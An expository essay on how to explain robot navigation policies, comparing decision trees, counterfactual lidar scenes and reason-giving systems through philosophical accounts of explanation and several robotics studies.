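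*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training method. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that training arrives at a single best answer. They have no such proof for deep neural networks. Nobody trained the five-sector tree, but suppose that CART fitted it to a list of the 32 situations. All five sectors separate "stop" from "drive" equally well, so CART would break a five-way tie at the top node, a four-way tie at the next, and so on, which allows 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible trees. They all choose the same action in every situation, but they test the sectors in different orders. CART's steps are public and simple, but knowing them isn't enough to predict which tree it will produce. Real navigation trees are less transparent in this sense, because CART fits them to a network whose own training isn't guaranteed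 to reach a single best answer.

Rudin sees this kind of instability as an advantage. If many trees perform equally well, an expert can choose the easiest one to read. For the toy robot, that might be the tree that tests the middle sector first. XAI-N also fits several trees, but it keeps the one that performs best.

Lipton concludes that trees aren't interpretable by nature, and that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network. Calling trees "inherently interpretable" is therefore too strong. The five-sector tree is simulatable and very nearly decomposable, but MSVIPER's 411-node tree is interpretable only one decision at a time.

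### Räz's account of trees

Lipton's categories describe when a tree is readable, but not what a reader learns from it. The philosopher Tim Räz (2024) addresses this in *ML interpretability* by asking what it takes to understand the function a model computes, meaning the overall relation between its inputs and outputs. He leaves aside how training produced the function and whether it is right about the world. On his account, people grasp a function to the extent that they can say how changing the input would change the output, or predict its general behaviour without calculating.

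Take a robot that measures only two distances, one straight ahead and one to the left. It drives forward if the way ahead is clear for more than a metre. Otherwise it turns left if there is more than a metre of space on the left, and turns right if there isn't. Plot the distance ahead along the bottom of a sheet of paper and the distance to the left up the side, and the policy divides the sheet into three rectangles, with one action in each. Räz writes the general form as

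f(x) = c₁ · I(x ∈ R₁) + c₂ · I(x ∈ R₂) + …

Each R is a rectangular region, or a box when there are more than two inputs. Each c is the output for that region, and I is 1 if the input x lies inside the region and 0 if it doesn't. The boxes don't overlap, so exactly one term counts. Räz assumes the outputs are numbers. For a robot with a fixed set of actions, each c is an action and the formula becomes a lookup, but the boxes stay the same.

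According to Räz, this structure makes trees understandable for two main reasons. The output is constant throughout each box, so someone who knows the box "more than a metre ahead" knows what the robot does at 1.5 metres and at 3, whatever is on the left. The boxes are also easy to describe. An arbitrary patchwork of boxes might not be, but a tree makes its boxes by splitting the space again and again, and the tests on the way to a leaf describe the leaf's box. (He adds that a series of yes-or-no decisions is easy to follow, but this concerns how the model arrives at its output.)

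Linear models are understandable for a different reason. Moving an obstacle ten centimetres closer changes a linear model's output by the same amount everywhere, so anyone who understands the model at one point understands it at all of them. With a tree, however, knowing what it does in one box of sensor readings reveals nothing about the next. A reader has to understand how the tree divides all the readings into boxes, which gets harder as the tree grows.

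Räz therefore limits his claim to small trees. He doesn't say how small, because he thinks interpretability comes in degrees. A tree with no size limit can fit any finite set of data perfectly, so being a tree doesn't guarantee that a model is interpretable. Interpretability also tends to fall as the number of inputs rises, but this need not happen with a small tree, because a reader can ignore every input the tree never tests. MSVIPER's outdoor tree, which has eight tests, is a good example.

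### What survives when the function drives a robot

Räz deals with models that predict a number and sets reinforcement learning aside. Unlike most predictions, a robot's action changes what the robot senses next. To understand its behaviour over ten seconds, a reader has to know which box of sensor readings each action leads to, and the tree doesn't contain that information.

Suppose one leaf turns the robot left when something is close on the right, and another turns it right when something is close on the left. Both rules are sensible, but in a narrow corridor the left turn may bring the robot close to the left wall and the right turn may bring it back, so that it swings from side to side. Whether this happens depends on the width of the corridor and how far the robot moves between decisions, so someone could know both rules perfectly and still not predict it.

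Freezing is easier to see in a tree than oscillation, because a robot standing still in front of a motionless obstacle soon gets the same readings at every step and so stays in the same box. This is consistent with XAI-N, whose software can look for freezing in the tree itself but needs a simulation to find oscillation.

Räz's account therefore still holds for single commands. A reader can know exactly which sensor readings produce a left turn and how much those readings could vary without changing the command. To understand behavior over many steps, the reader also needs to know how the robot and its surroundings move. Rudin and colleagues, who are generally optimistic about readable models, list interpretable reinforcement learning as one of ten open challenges.

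### Small trees for mazes

One mathematical result does cover whole routes. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, consider an agent on an endless grid that moves one step at a time towards a goal, around rectangular obstacles. They prove that for every such maze there is a decision tree that always takes a shortest route, and that its depth grows no faster than

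log k + 2ᵈ

up to a constant factor, where k is the number of obstacles and d the number of dimensions. On a flat floor the second term is fixed. Doubling the number of obstacles then adds only a few tests to the longest path.

In the proof, Mansour and colleagues extend the sides of every obstacle into straight lines across the whole maze and add lines through the goal. The points where these lines cross are called corners. They show that some shortest route always runs from corner to corner, which reduces an endless grid to a finite list of points. A standard algorithm then computes each corner's distance from the goal. The tree first finds the lines on either side of the agent, halving the number of candidates with each test. Then, for each corner of the surrounding rectangle, it adds the agent's distance from the corner to the corner's distance from the goal, and it picks the corner with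 the shortest total.

With ten obstacles whose sides don't line up, there are 21 lines in each direction. The tree uses five tests to locate the agent in each direction and three to compare the corners, so it is about 13 tests deep. But the lines cut the floor into as many as 22 × 22 = 484 rectangles, and the tree has to handle each one separately. Mansour and colleagues measure complexity by depth alone, so their result guarantees short paths but not a tree that anyone could take in as a whole.

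The tests can also be harder to read than "is sector 3 blocked?", because the tree may test weighted sums of its inputs. Suppose that the agent is at (x, y) in a rectangle with one corner at (0, 0), which is 10 steps from the goal, and the opposite corner at (6, 4), which is 8 steps from it. Going by the first corner takes x + y + 10 steps, and going by the second takes (6 − x) + (4 − y) + 8. The first route is at least as short when

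x + y ≤ 4

Kohler and colleagues object that Mansour and colleagues call such trees interpretable without checking that they are, and cite earlier user studies in which people found ordinary trees easier to understand than trees with weighted sums. The objection is fair, because the proof is not about human readers. In the trees' defence, most of the tests compare one coordinate with one line, and the sums compare the lengths of two routes. Someone who knew that could make sense of x + y ≤ 4, but couldn't work it out from the test alone, because the distances of 10 and 8 have been combined into the 4.

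A bigger difficulty for a lidar robot is that the maze tree takes the agent's position as input and has the obstacles' positions built into its tests. If someone moves a box, the engineers need a new tree, whereas XAI-N's robot has to cope with boxes that nobody has mapped. The theorem shows that a tree can match the best possible policy when the map is known, and Mansour and colleagues extend it to agents whose moves sometimes fail at random. The theorem doesn't establish whether a small tree can steer well from sensor readings in an unfamiliar room.

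### Grote's doubts about simplicity

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, the philosopher Thomas Grote (2023) defends readable models in medicine, but with reservations that also apply to robots. He doubts that a decision tree can match the best neural networks on demanding tasks. He also points out that Rudin's denial of a trade-off between readability and accuracy rests on the cases examined so far, and that a better network could refute it for any given task. The evidence from navigation is mixed. MSVIPER's trees matched the expert network at avoiding obstacles but did much worse at finding and following a person.

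Grote replies on Rudin's behalf that engineers can use a complex model to discover what works, and then remove much of the complexity before they put anything into service. Distillation does this. In his view, though, the models that come close to the best networks in medicine are mostly hybrids, which combine a neural network with some readable parts and blur the line between built-in and added explanations. The line is clear for navigation trees, because a robot can run without a surrogate tree but not without a replacement tree.

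His other doubt is about size. With enough nodes, a tree's overall workings become hard to know even though every node is simple. Rudin would probably agree, since she criticises CART for producing trees with perhaps 200 conditions where five would do. She prefers algorithms that minimise

share of errors + λ × size

where λ is the price of each extra leaf. In her example λ is 0.01, so a leaf has to remove at least one percentage point of error to be worth keeping. At that price, the 311-leaf tree from XAI-N's freezing experiment would score at least 3.11 even if it copied the expert perfectly. A single leaf that always named the same action would score 1.01 at worst, and lower is better. Engineers can choose a smaller λ, so this doesn't prove that the tree is too big, but the models Rudin has in mind are clearly much smaller. Vos and Verwer's seven-test tree is closer to what she recommends,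 though their method can't yet handle a lidar grid.

Rudin also replies that even when a model fills several pages, the reason for each decision can be short. She imagines a lender whose model contains hundreds of separate grounds for refusal. A rejected applicant needs to see only one that applies, because it would have been enough for refusal regardless of the rest of the application. Similarly, someone who asks why a robot made a particular left turn needs only one path through the tree, which has at most 16 tests in MSVIPER's case.

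This is probably the best defence of navigation trees at their present size, but it gives up the understanding of the whole function that Räz valued, and with it much of the ability to predict what the robot will do elsewhere. Even the short reason may be longer than necessary. *No silver bullet* argues that readable models still need computed explanations, because the reasons people find by inspecting the models can include features that made no difference to the decision.

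## The view that an explanation must say what would have changed the action

Some philosophers hold that explaining an outcome means showing what it depended on, and that anyone who knows this can say how the outcome would have differed in other circumstances. A decision tree may test a patch of floor before selecting a left turn, even though the robot would have turned left whatever was on the patch. These philosophers would leave that patch out of the explanation.

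### Woodward's account

A long, straight wire with an electric charge spread evenly along it creates a field of strength

E = λ / (2πε₀r)

where λ is the charge per metre, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. The philosopher James Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, points out that a physicist can use this formula for more than the field as it is. With double the charge the field would be twice as strong, and at double the distance it would be half as strong. Whether the wire is copper or iron makes no difference, so the formula leaves it out. On Woodward's account, the physicist has explained the field because the formula answers questions like these.

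A fact can guarantee an outcome without explaining it. No man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, but the pills don't explain why a particular man isn't pregnant, because he wouldn't be pregnant without them either.

When Woodward asks what would have changed an outcome, he considers only changes made by an *intervention*, which alters the supposed cause and can affect the outcome only through that cause. When air pressure falls, a barometer's needle drops and a storm follows, but holding the needle in place wouldn't prevent the storm, so the storm doesn't depend on the needle. On a robot, an engineer could intervene on the reading for sector 3 by overwriting only that number just before the policy runs. If the command to the wheels changes, the robot's action depended on that reading.

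The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* sets out the requirements more formally. To explain why E has its present value, we need the actual value of C and a true rule E = f(C). The rule must also correctly give what E would be for other values of C, but it needn't do so for all of them. For example, a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, but only up to a limit. For a robot, C is the list of features, E is the command and f is the policy. Whether the policy is a tree or a network, it correctly gives the command the robot would issue for any list of feature values, because it is the program that computes the command.

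### Why this rather than that

Woodward's account doesn't specify which of the many possible changes a person wants to hear about. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. A major finding is that people who ask why something happened nearly always want to know why it happened *rather than* something else, even if they don't name the alternative. He calls the event the "fact" and the alternative the "foil".

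The right answer depends on the foil, the alternative with which the robot's action is contrasted. A box in a robot's way explains why it turned left rather than driving straight on, but not why it turned left rather than right, because the box is a reason to turn either way.

Miller's second finding is that people want only a few of the causes. One psychologist diagrammed a story about a fatal car accident that was only a few paragraphs long, and the diagram had more than 20 events and 30 causes. People pick out one or two causes, favouring those that are unusual, deliberate or recent, or that separate the fact from the foil. They say that the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded because of faulty seals, and don't mention the oxygen in the air. In an experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon, people asked to describe robots mentioned many of their features, while those asked to explain why the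 robots belonged to a category concentrated on the features that distinguished it from other categories.

Miller concludes that extracting a chain of causes and displaying it isn't necessarily giving an explanation. This counts against printing a path of 16 tests and leaving the onlooker to find the one that matters. Van Bouwel and Weber disagree with him about the foil. They hold that some why-questions have none, and that the right answer to these is an unbroken causal chain. An engineer looking for a fault may well want the whole path.

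*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes questions that compare what happened with an imagined alternative from questions that compare two things that both happened, such as "Why did the robot pass this box on the left but the last one on the right?" A decision tree is convenient for the second kind because both paths start at the same node, so software can find the first test where they diverge. The two situations differ on that test, although changing its result alone might have led to a third action.

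### Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz on the slide to interpretation

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz argue in *Explaining in Time* (2021) that robotics researchers have lowered their standards for explanation. Philosophers used to require an explanation to derive the outcome from general principles or to identify its causes. Neural networks make both difficult, so researchers have settled for "interpretation", an approximate account that is easier to produce and that people can understand, but that may get the causes wrong.

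They illustrate the difference with a flagpole. Someone who knows the angle of the sun and the length of the shadow can calculate the flagpole's height, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Similarly, a pattern in a robot's behaviour may be good enough to predict the behaviour without being what produces it. Their argument applies to decision trees. An engineer could rewrite every leaf of a surrogate tree and the robot would drive exactly as before, so the tree, like the shadow, doesn't explain the behaviour. Changing a replacement tree does change what the robot does. When Roth and colleagues changed 11 nodes of XAI-N's tree, the robot largely stopped oscillating.

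Arnold and colleagues want robots that work among people to explain an action by giving its actual causes inside the robot, the purpose it served, and any social rules the robot followed or broke. They describe a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that waited on the ramp between pavement and road for a crossing light, trapping a student in a wheelchair in the street. Its designers had made it wait there. A full list of the robot's tests might have shown why it stood still, but could not have shown that it was blocking someone, because the robot had no concept of blocking.

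One system, tested in a simulated shop, uses explicit rules. The robot should leave with as many items as possible, but must never leave with anything it hasn't bought, and the second rule always takes priority. The robot can afford only one of the two items, a watch and a pair of glasses, and buys the glasses. If someone asks why it didn't leave with everything, the software searches for the best plan in which it does, finds that this plan involves stealing, and replies that it would have broken a more important rule. The answer describes what would have happened otherwise, based on the same rules used to choose the robot's plan. But the method assumes that the robot can observe everything relevant and that its actions never have chance results. Neither assumption holds for a lidar robot in a busy hall.

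A replacement tree meets only the first demand. For example, Roth and colleagues designed one of XAI-N's repairs to keep the robot out of people's way, but the repaired tree contains only the resulting actions, not that aim.

Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, set a lower standard for accuracy. They think a practical explanation need only be approximately true, as long as it bears on the purpose of the question and helps the listener act in a more informed way. By this standard, a surrogate tree could explain a network. This is reasonable for a passer-by who wants to know which way to step, but much less so for someone investigating a crash, because a tree that is right on average may be wrong about the moments before the crash.

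### Altered scenes for a lidar robot

One way to meet the causal demand without replacing the network is to look for a similar situation in which the network would have acted differently. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) provides the model for this, a statement telling a rejected borrower that they earned £30,000 and would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes the use of such statements for trained policies as still limited to simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. Remman and Lekkas (2025) provide an exception in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*, where they tried their method on a real robot.

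The robot is a TurtleBot3, a small research vehicle. Its network receives 180 distances, one for every two degrees of a full circle, and three numbers for the position of the goal. It outputs a forward speed and a turning speed, each between −1 and 1, with positive turns to the left. The user names a range of commands, such as "reverse without turning much", and the software searches for a scene that would produce one:

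1. It makes up 100 scenes by placing shapes at random around the robot. Six numbers describe each shape: whether it is a circle or a rectangle, where it is, which way it faces and how big it is.
2. For each scene, it traces the lidar's rays to the shapes and calculates the distances. It then combines these with the original readings. In the reported robot experiments it kept the shorter distance for each ray, as if someone had put the shapes into the existing room.
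3. It gives the combined readings to the network. A scene scores badly if the command is far outside the requested range and, if the user wants a similar scene, if the readings have changed a lot. Scenes with a shape too close to the sensor are out.
4. It mixes the numbers from the best scenes, changes some at random, and repeats the process for up to 100 rounds.

Step 1 keeps the scenes realistic because the software can only move shapes, not edit individual readings. Moving a shape changes the readings from all the beams that hit it. Five shapes take only 30 numbers to describe, compared with 180 readings. For comparison, Remman and Lekkas adapted DiCE, a general-purpose program that edits the inputs directly. They used both programs to find what would make the robot reverse when it had walls on both sides and the goal ahead. DiCE returned what looked like noise, while their method returned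 a recognisable scene. They admit that the comparison may favour their method, since they designed it for lidar.

For a robot in a large, empty room, the software took 206 seconds to generate ten scenes in which the network would make the robot reverse. Remman and Lekkas show four of these scenes, all with an obstacle directly in front of the robot. When they set up a cardboard box to match one of the scenes, the robot did begin by reversing.

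Another test went less well. The robot was backing away to the left from a large box, and Remman and Lekkas tried to trick it into crashing by asking the software what would make it drive forward. After 40 seconds, the software oddly proposed more obstacles in front. When they added a small box, the robot did start forward, but then it shuffled back and forth, turned right and drove around both boxes. The software's proposal correctly predicted the first command but not what the robot did next.

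Remman and Lekkas had also noticed that the robot often turned left. They simulated a box 2.5 metres ahead, for which the network chose nearly full speed and a nearly full left turn (0.964 for both). They then looked for scenes in which the robot would drive just as fast but turn right, allowing one added shape. All 100 scenes had the added obstacle on the left, even when they stopped rewarding similarity to the original. They conclude that the robot turns left by default and turns right only if something is in the way.

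This is useful to know, and hard to learn from 180 distances and a list of weights. But it only partly answers "Why left rather than right?" An obstacle on the left would have changed the action, yet with only a box ahead, the right was as open as the left, so the asymmetry must be in the network. The reward depended on the distance to the goal, the distance to the nearest obstacle and whether the robot drove backwards. None of these favours either side, so the preference is probably an accident of training. A hundred scenes out of a hundred also isn't a proof, because the search could add only one shape, couldn't remove the box and may have missed some scenes.

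### What a tree adds

Remman and Lekkas got these answers from a network. Their software only has to feed in readings and check the resulting command, so it would work just as well on a tree. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), Weld and Bansal propose the ability to answer what-if questions as a better test of a model than simulatability. They note that anyone who can work through a model by hand can answer such questions, but the reverse isn't true. A network passes this test if the questioner has a computer, which can recalculate the command almost instantly.

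Woodward's account doesn't obviously favour trees either. Critics say it always favours the most detailed description, because more detail lets us answer more what-if questions, and a network's weights let us answer every such question about its commands. If trees explain better, it must be because they make the answers easier to find or use.

A change that would have altered the robot's action is easier to find with a decision tree than with a network. Suppose someone asks for the smallest change to XAI-N's floor grids that would have made the robot drive straight. With a network, the obvious method is to change each of the 210 patch features in turn, then every pair (21,945), then every group of three (about 1.5 million), and so on. With a tree, software can go through the leaves labelled "drive straight", count how many features would have to change to reach each one, and take the lowest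 count. The XAI-N tree with 621 nodes has only 311 leaves.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that this contrast is general. For a class of diagrams that includes decision trees with yes-or-no features, the time needed to find the smallest change grows manageably with the diagram's size. For networks with several layers, the problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take impractically long in the worst case. Real cases may be easier. Remman and Lekkas got answers in minutes, but their search can't guarantee that no smaller change exists.

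A tree also gives a complete list of alternatives. To investigate a preference for left turns, an engineer could print every leaf that outputs a right turn, along with the tests leading to it. MSVIPER's tree for avoiding obstacles has 206 leaves in total, so the list would be long but finite. If it were empty, the engineer would know that no sensor readings could make the robot turn right. The engineer could not establish this about a network by sampling scenes, however many were tested.

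White and Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, argue on philosophical grounds, following Woodward, that an explanation needs a general rule as well as the counterfactual examples that follow from it. In their illustration, Mr Jones earns $32,000 and learns that he would have got a loan with $35,000. He doesn't learn whether $34,000 would have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA, or whether smaller rises would have helped at all. Their program, CLEAR, fits an equation to a model's outputs around one case. For a network that estimates whether people earn over $50,000, the equation predicted that one person's probability would rise to 0.61 if they were married. The network's actual output was 0.57.

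A replacement tree has no such error, because it is the rule that picks the action. In this sense, Roth and colleagues are right to say in the MSVIPER paper that cause and effect are apparent in a tree. White and Garcez say it is unclear how far a method that fits small trees around single cases could be made to satisfy Woodward's definition. But Woodward asks for a rule that gives the right outcome when its inputs change, and a tree that steers the robot does this for every input.

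### Scenes that no room could contain

CLEAR and LIME, an older program of the same type, both assume that each input can change while the others stay the same. Lidar readings rarely change that way. A box 40 centimetres wide and 1.2 metres away covers nine or ten of the TurtleBot's 180 readings. If just one of them changed to three metres, the readings would represent a box with a slot about four centimetres wide cut through it. DiCE produced its noise by making many changes like this.

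A single test in a tree invites the same mistake. Take a robot with this small tree:

```
left patch occupied?    -- yes -->  turn right
      | no
middle patch occupied?  -- yes -->  stop
      | no
drive forward
```

One box covers both patches, and the robot turns right. According to the tree, it would have stopped if the left patch alone had been free. But removing the box would have freed both patches, and the robot would have driven forward. An onlooker can therefore read the tree's first test correctly and still wrongly conclude that the robot would have stopped without the box.

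XAI-N's features make this worse because they cover three successive sweeps. A stationary box occupies its patch in all three, so changing only the latest value describes a box that vanished between the last two sweeps. The tree assigns an action to every combination of features, including this one, and that action may be very different from what the robot does on an empty floor.

Woodward has a reply in principle, because he explicitly says that the change in a what-if question may be physically impossible. An engineer can also overwrite one feature in the robot's software, even if nobody could make that change in the room. "With this feature changed, the tree would have output 'stop'" is therefore a true causal claim about the controller. But most people who watch a robot are asking what it would have done if the box had been taken away. That is an intervention on the box rather than on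 a feature, and it has a different answer, which the tree alone does not provide.

To answer them, software has to change objects and recalculate the readings, as Remman and Lekkas do. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, do something similar for whole journeys. They simulated cars steered by neural networks among 15 to 19 obstacles and collected drives that ended in a crash. Their program removes whole obstacles, leaves the others in place, and reruns the drive each time, looking for a small group whose removal would have prevented the crash. It can't remove the obstacle that the car hit, because that would make the search too easy. Simulating the entire drive also avoids the problem with Remman and Lekkas's robot, which started forward as predicted but then went around the boxes.

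The search takes time. It took between 52 and 2,305 simulated drives, depending on the track and the number of obstacles. When Yaacov and colleagues used the results to find a similar scene without the crash, 400 drives usually took between 7 and 20 minutes. Replacing the network with a tree would save little time, since each drive would still have to be simulated.

Engineers can also choose features that can change independently. Remman and Lekkas describe earlier work on robots that used trees with a linear formula at each leaf to find altered situations in real time. The method could propose impossible situations when the inputs depended on each other, and its developers' remedy was to redesign the inputs. With raw lidar patches, a tree's list of alternatives covers every combination of features, but some of those combinations may be impossible in a room. To find out which are possible,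 an engineer could take each leaf in turn and search for an arrangement of objects that leads to it, though a failed search wouldn't prove that no such arrangement exists.

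## The view that an explanation must give reasons its listener can use

People explain each other's actions by aims and beliefs, for example that a woman crossed the road because she wanted bread and thought the bakery was open. They expect much the same from robots. The explanations collected for *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) refer to what a robot knows, wants and notices, for instance that it noticed the fuel tank was low. They don't resemble a decision tree's tests on patches of floor. On the view in this section, a list of such tests may be accurate and still fail as an explanation, because the listener can't use it.

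### Zerilli's case for beliefs and aims

The philosopher John Zerilli defends explanations of this everyday kind in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022). Suppose a council bans tall buildings. Scanning its members' brains during the vote would give a very full record of how the decision came about, but it would be far more useful to hear that they wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities and believed tall buildings would spoil them. Zerilli argues that if this kind of explanation is good enough for human decisions, it should normally be good enough for machines that take over the same jobs.

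Zerilli borrows Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess computer can assume that it knows the rules and wants to win, rank the 20 or 30 available moves, and expect one of the best few. This is much easier than reading the program. Zerilli claims only that something in machines can play the same role as beliefs when we interpret their behaviour, not that machines literally have beliefs.

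An explanation good enough for judging a decision must be brief and must let people predict the system's outputs for new inputs much better than chance. Prediction tests the explanation, because factors that really produced a decision should produce it again. Prediction alone isn't enough, since anyone with a copy of a network could run it and predict its outputs perfectly without understanding them.

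Unlike Rudin, Zerilli doesn't require an explanation to match the system's inner workings. In a case like her COMPAS example, he calls an explanation that wrongly cites race somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores. By the same reasoning, a surrogate tree that tests for walls could be a good explanation of a network that reacts to people, until the robot reached an empty corridor and the tree no longer predicted its behavior.

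He says that decision trees can be explained without any talk of beliefs, and that such an explanation is fine if it is brief and predictive. He suggests that we should expect deeper explanations of simpler systems. So an engineer whose robot runs on a small tree has little excuse for answering only that "it wanted to get to the door".

### Reasons that moved the system

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) set a stricter requirement in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They discuss software that advises the person who makes the final decision, such as a hiring manager, but their distinctions also apply to someone supervising a robot.

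A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. A *motivating* reason is whatever the agent acted on, whether or not it was true. People who eat spinach for its iron have a motivating reason, although spinach isn't a good source of iron. Suppose a reflection makes the lidar register an obstacle in an empty doorway, and the robot stops. The supposed obstacle is the motivating reason, but there is no normative reason to stop. Baum and colleagues want explanations to give motivating reasons because these expose the mistake.

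On this view, a system doesn't have to be aware of its reasons. A piece of information counts as a motivating reason if it plays the right role in determining the output. An explanation can leave out most of this information, as people do when they explain themselves, but it should cite only information that contributed to the output. For networks whose workings nobody can follow, the view allows an approximate explanation based on a simpler model that behaves like the original on similar inputs.

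The supervisor can then identify which part of the robot's decision she disagrees with. If the robot stopped because it detected an obstacle in the doorway, she can look and see that there isn't one. If it stopped because the gap was narrow, she may accept the width but think the gap was wide enough.

Baum and colleagues also argue that knowing what would have changed a decision isn't always enough. In their example, hiring software rejects an applicant called April, whose mother bribed Yale to admit her. The manager learns that the software would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. He still doesn't know whether the bribe counted against her directly or only cancelled the value of her degree, and he might accept only one of these reasons. A path through a navigation tree similarly doesn't show how each condition affected the decision. Before a right turn, it may contain "patch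 ahead occupied" and "left patch occupied". The box ahead is presumably the reason to turn, while the obstacle on the left only rules out turning left, but the path lists both in the same form.

### How WHY composes an answer

Some robots choose their actions in a way that makes reasons easy to extract. *WHY*, the system that answers a walking companion's questions, works with a controller called SemaFORR. Its designers wrote small procedures, called Advisors, that each represent one consideration, such as getting close to the target. A few Advisors are strict rules that can select a move towards a target in plain view or rule out a move that would bring the robot too close to a wall. If these rules don't select an action, the other Advisors score each remaining action from 0 to 10, and the robot takes the one with the highest total.

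The designers give an example with four Advisors and four actions. Action 4 is a long move forward.

| What the Advisor favours | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Support for action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting close to the target | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.49 |
| Keeping away from obstacles | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Using well-travelled areas | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | −0.34 |
| Going somewhere unfamiliar | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | −0.78 |
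| Total | 5 | 19 | 21 | 22 | |

Action 4 wins with 22 points. To explain why, the software calculates how strongly each Advisor preferred it to the alternatives:

support = (score for this action − Advisor's average score) / standard deviation of the Advisor's scores

The first Advisor's average is 3 and its standard deviation is 4.69, so its support is (10 − 3) / 4.69 = 1.49. The software translates values between 0.75 and 1.5 as "want" and values between −1.5 and −0.75 as "don't want", and leaves out anything weaker. The robot therefore tells its companion that it decided to move forward a lot because it wants to get close to the target, although it doesn't want to go somewhere it has already been.

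If the companion asks why it didn't take action 2, the software looks for the Advisors that differed most between the two actions. The robot answers that action 2 would have let them go somewhere new, but that it felt slightly more strongly about action 4 because that action gets them closer to the target. If the companion asks how sure it is, the robot replies that it isn't sure, because its reasons conflict.

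All of this comes from the scores that selected the action, so it is much closer to the robot's real reasons than a story made up afterwards. But it doesn't reliably show which reasons determined the choice. Without the Advisor that favours keeping away from obstacles, actions 3 and 4 would have tied at 12 points and the software would have picked between them at random. The explanation omits that Advisor but includes the reluctance to revisit places, even though action 4 would have won without it.

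The answer about confidence has a worse problem, because the formula for conflict uses only the action's total, here 22 out of a possible 40. Four Advisors that each gave the action 5.5 points would produce the same total, so the robot would report conflicting reasons even though its Advisors agreed exactly.

In simulation, WHY explained 107,902 decisions on trips to 230 destinations in a 60-by-90-metre office, taking less than 3 milliseconds each on average. A standard formula rated the language as suitable for a child of about 11 or 12. For 55% of the decisions that went to a vote, the robot would have said that it wasn't sure. The designers chose the cutoffs between phrases by looking through thousands of decisions, and had not yet tested the explanations on people.

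They also suggest running SemaFORR alongside a different controller and explaining that controller's actions by whichever Advisors happen to support them. This would give up the system's main advantage. If a neural network turned the robot left and an Advisor also supported the left turn, the Advisor's reason would sound just as good, but it would have played no part in the decision, so Baum and colleagues would call it a confabulation.

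### Glowing furniture in virtual reality

A reason can be shown visually instead of stated in words. De Heuvel and colleagues tried showing people which objects influenced their robot's network. Their software calculates how much a tiny change in each lidar reading would change the robot's forward speed, and assigns the result to the object that the beam hit. A virtual-reality headset then outlines the objects in white, with thicker lines for larger values.

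Twenty-four people used the system with the outlines on or off, and with the lidar beams visible or hidden. Each person saw all four combinations, in 12 scenes apiece. In each scene, the robot drove among five objects for three seconds and stopped, and the participant ranked the objects by their importance to the robot. The researchers compared each ranking with the order given by the calculated values, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the average result of guessing.

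Agreement averaged 0.52 with the outlines and 0.42 without. Ignoring ties, people put about 76% of pairs in the right order with the outlines and about 71% without. The difference was statistically significant, but it is small considering that the outlines displayed the values that determined the correct order. The test therefore measures whether people can read the display and provides little evidence about whether they understand the robot. People did fairly well without the outlines, probably by choosing objects that were close to the robot or in its way.

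Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they felt they could perceive, understand and predict the robot. Their ratings averaged 4.6 with no display and about 5.5 with the outlines, the beams or both. Neither display had a significant effect on trust.

The outlines also leave out much that a listener would need. They concern only speed, so they can't explain a turn. The software drops the sign of each value, so an object looks the same whether moving it closer would slow the robot down or speed it up. It also rescales the values at every moment, so the most important reading always gets the top score, even if nothing nearby matters much. A listener can use "That chair matters to the robot" more easily than a lidar reading, but it doesn't give a reason for any particular action.

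### When people want an explanation

A robot that makes ten decisions a second can't explain them all, and its users wouldn't want it to. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), a study of robots that help clean a kitchen, found that people wanted explanations more when an action surprised them. They preferred short explanations that gave the intention behind the action and the relevant circumstances.

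People also want explanations when a robot fails. *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020) showed 372 people videos of a robot that was asked to hand over a cup and couldn't reach it. The researchers varied how the robot moved its arm and whether it shook its head, expecting that some of these movements might make an explanation unnecessary. But participants wanted an explanation in every case. They wanted to know why the robot had failed and, if it kept moving its arm, what it was trying to do.

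Papagni and Koeszegi (2022), in *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots*, add that people need explanations when they first meet a robot and don't yet know what it is for or what it can do. Papagni and Koeszegi think further explanations become unnecessary once the robot has proved reliable, and may even do harm.

People who can't see where they are going may need more. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* describes a four-legged robot that guides people along a corridor and comments on the route. Two blind or visually impaired people and ten sighted people wearing eye masks tried it. On a five-point scale, they were more satisfied with a comment every three seconds (3.74) than every two (3.26), although the more frequent comments also drew on a longer run of camera images. The sighted participants found the faster commentary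 excessive, but the two who were blind or visually impaired did not.

### Language models as narrators

The guide robot's comments come from a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The model receives a list of objects the camera has detected and the route a separate planner has chosen, and it writes at most eight words, such as a warning about a chair and the direction to move. The comments are fluent and useful, but the model's input doesn't include the planner's reasons for choosing the route. If the route bends near a chair, a comment that gives the chair as the reason is a guess.

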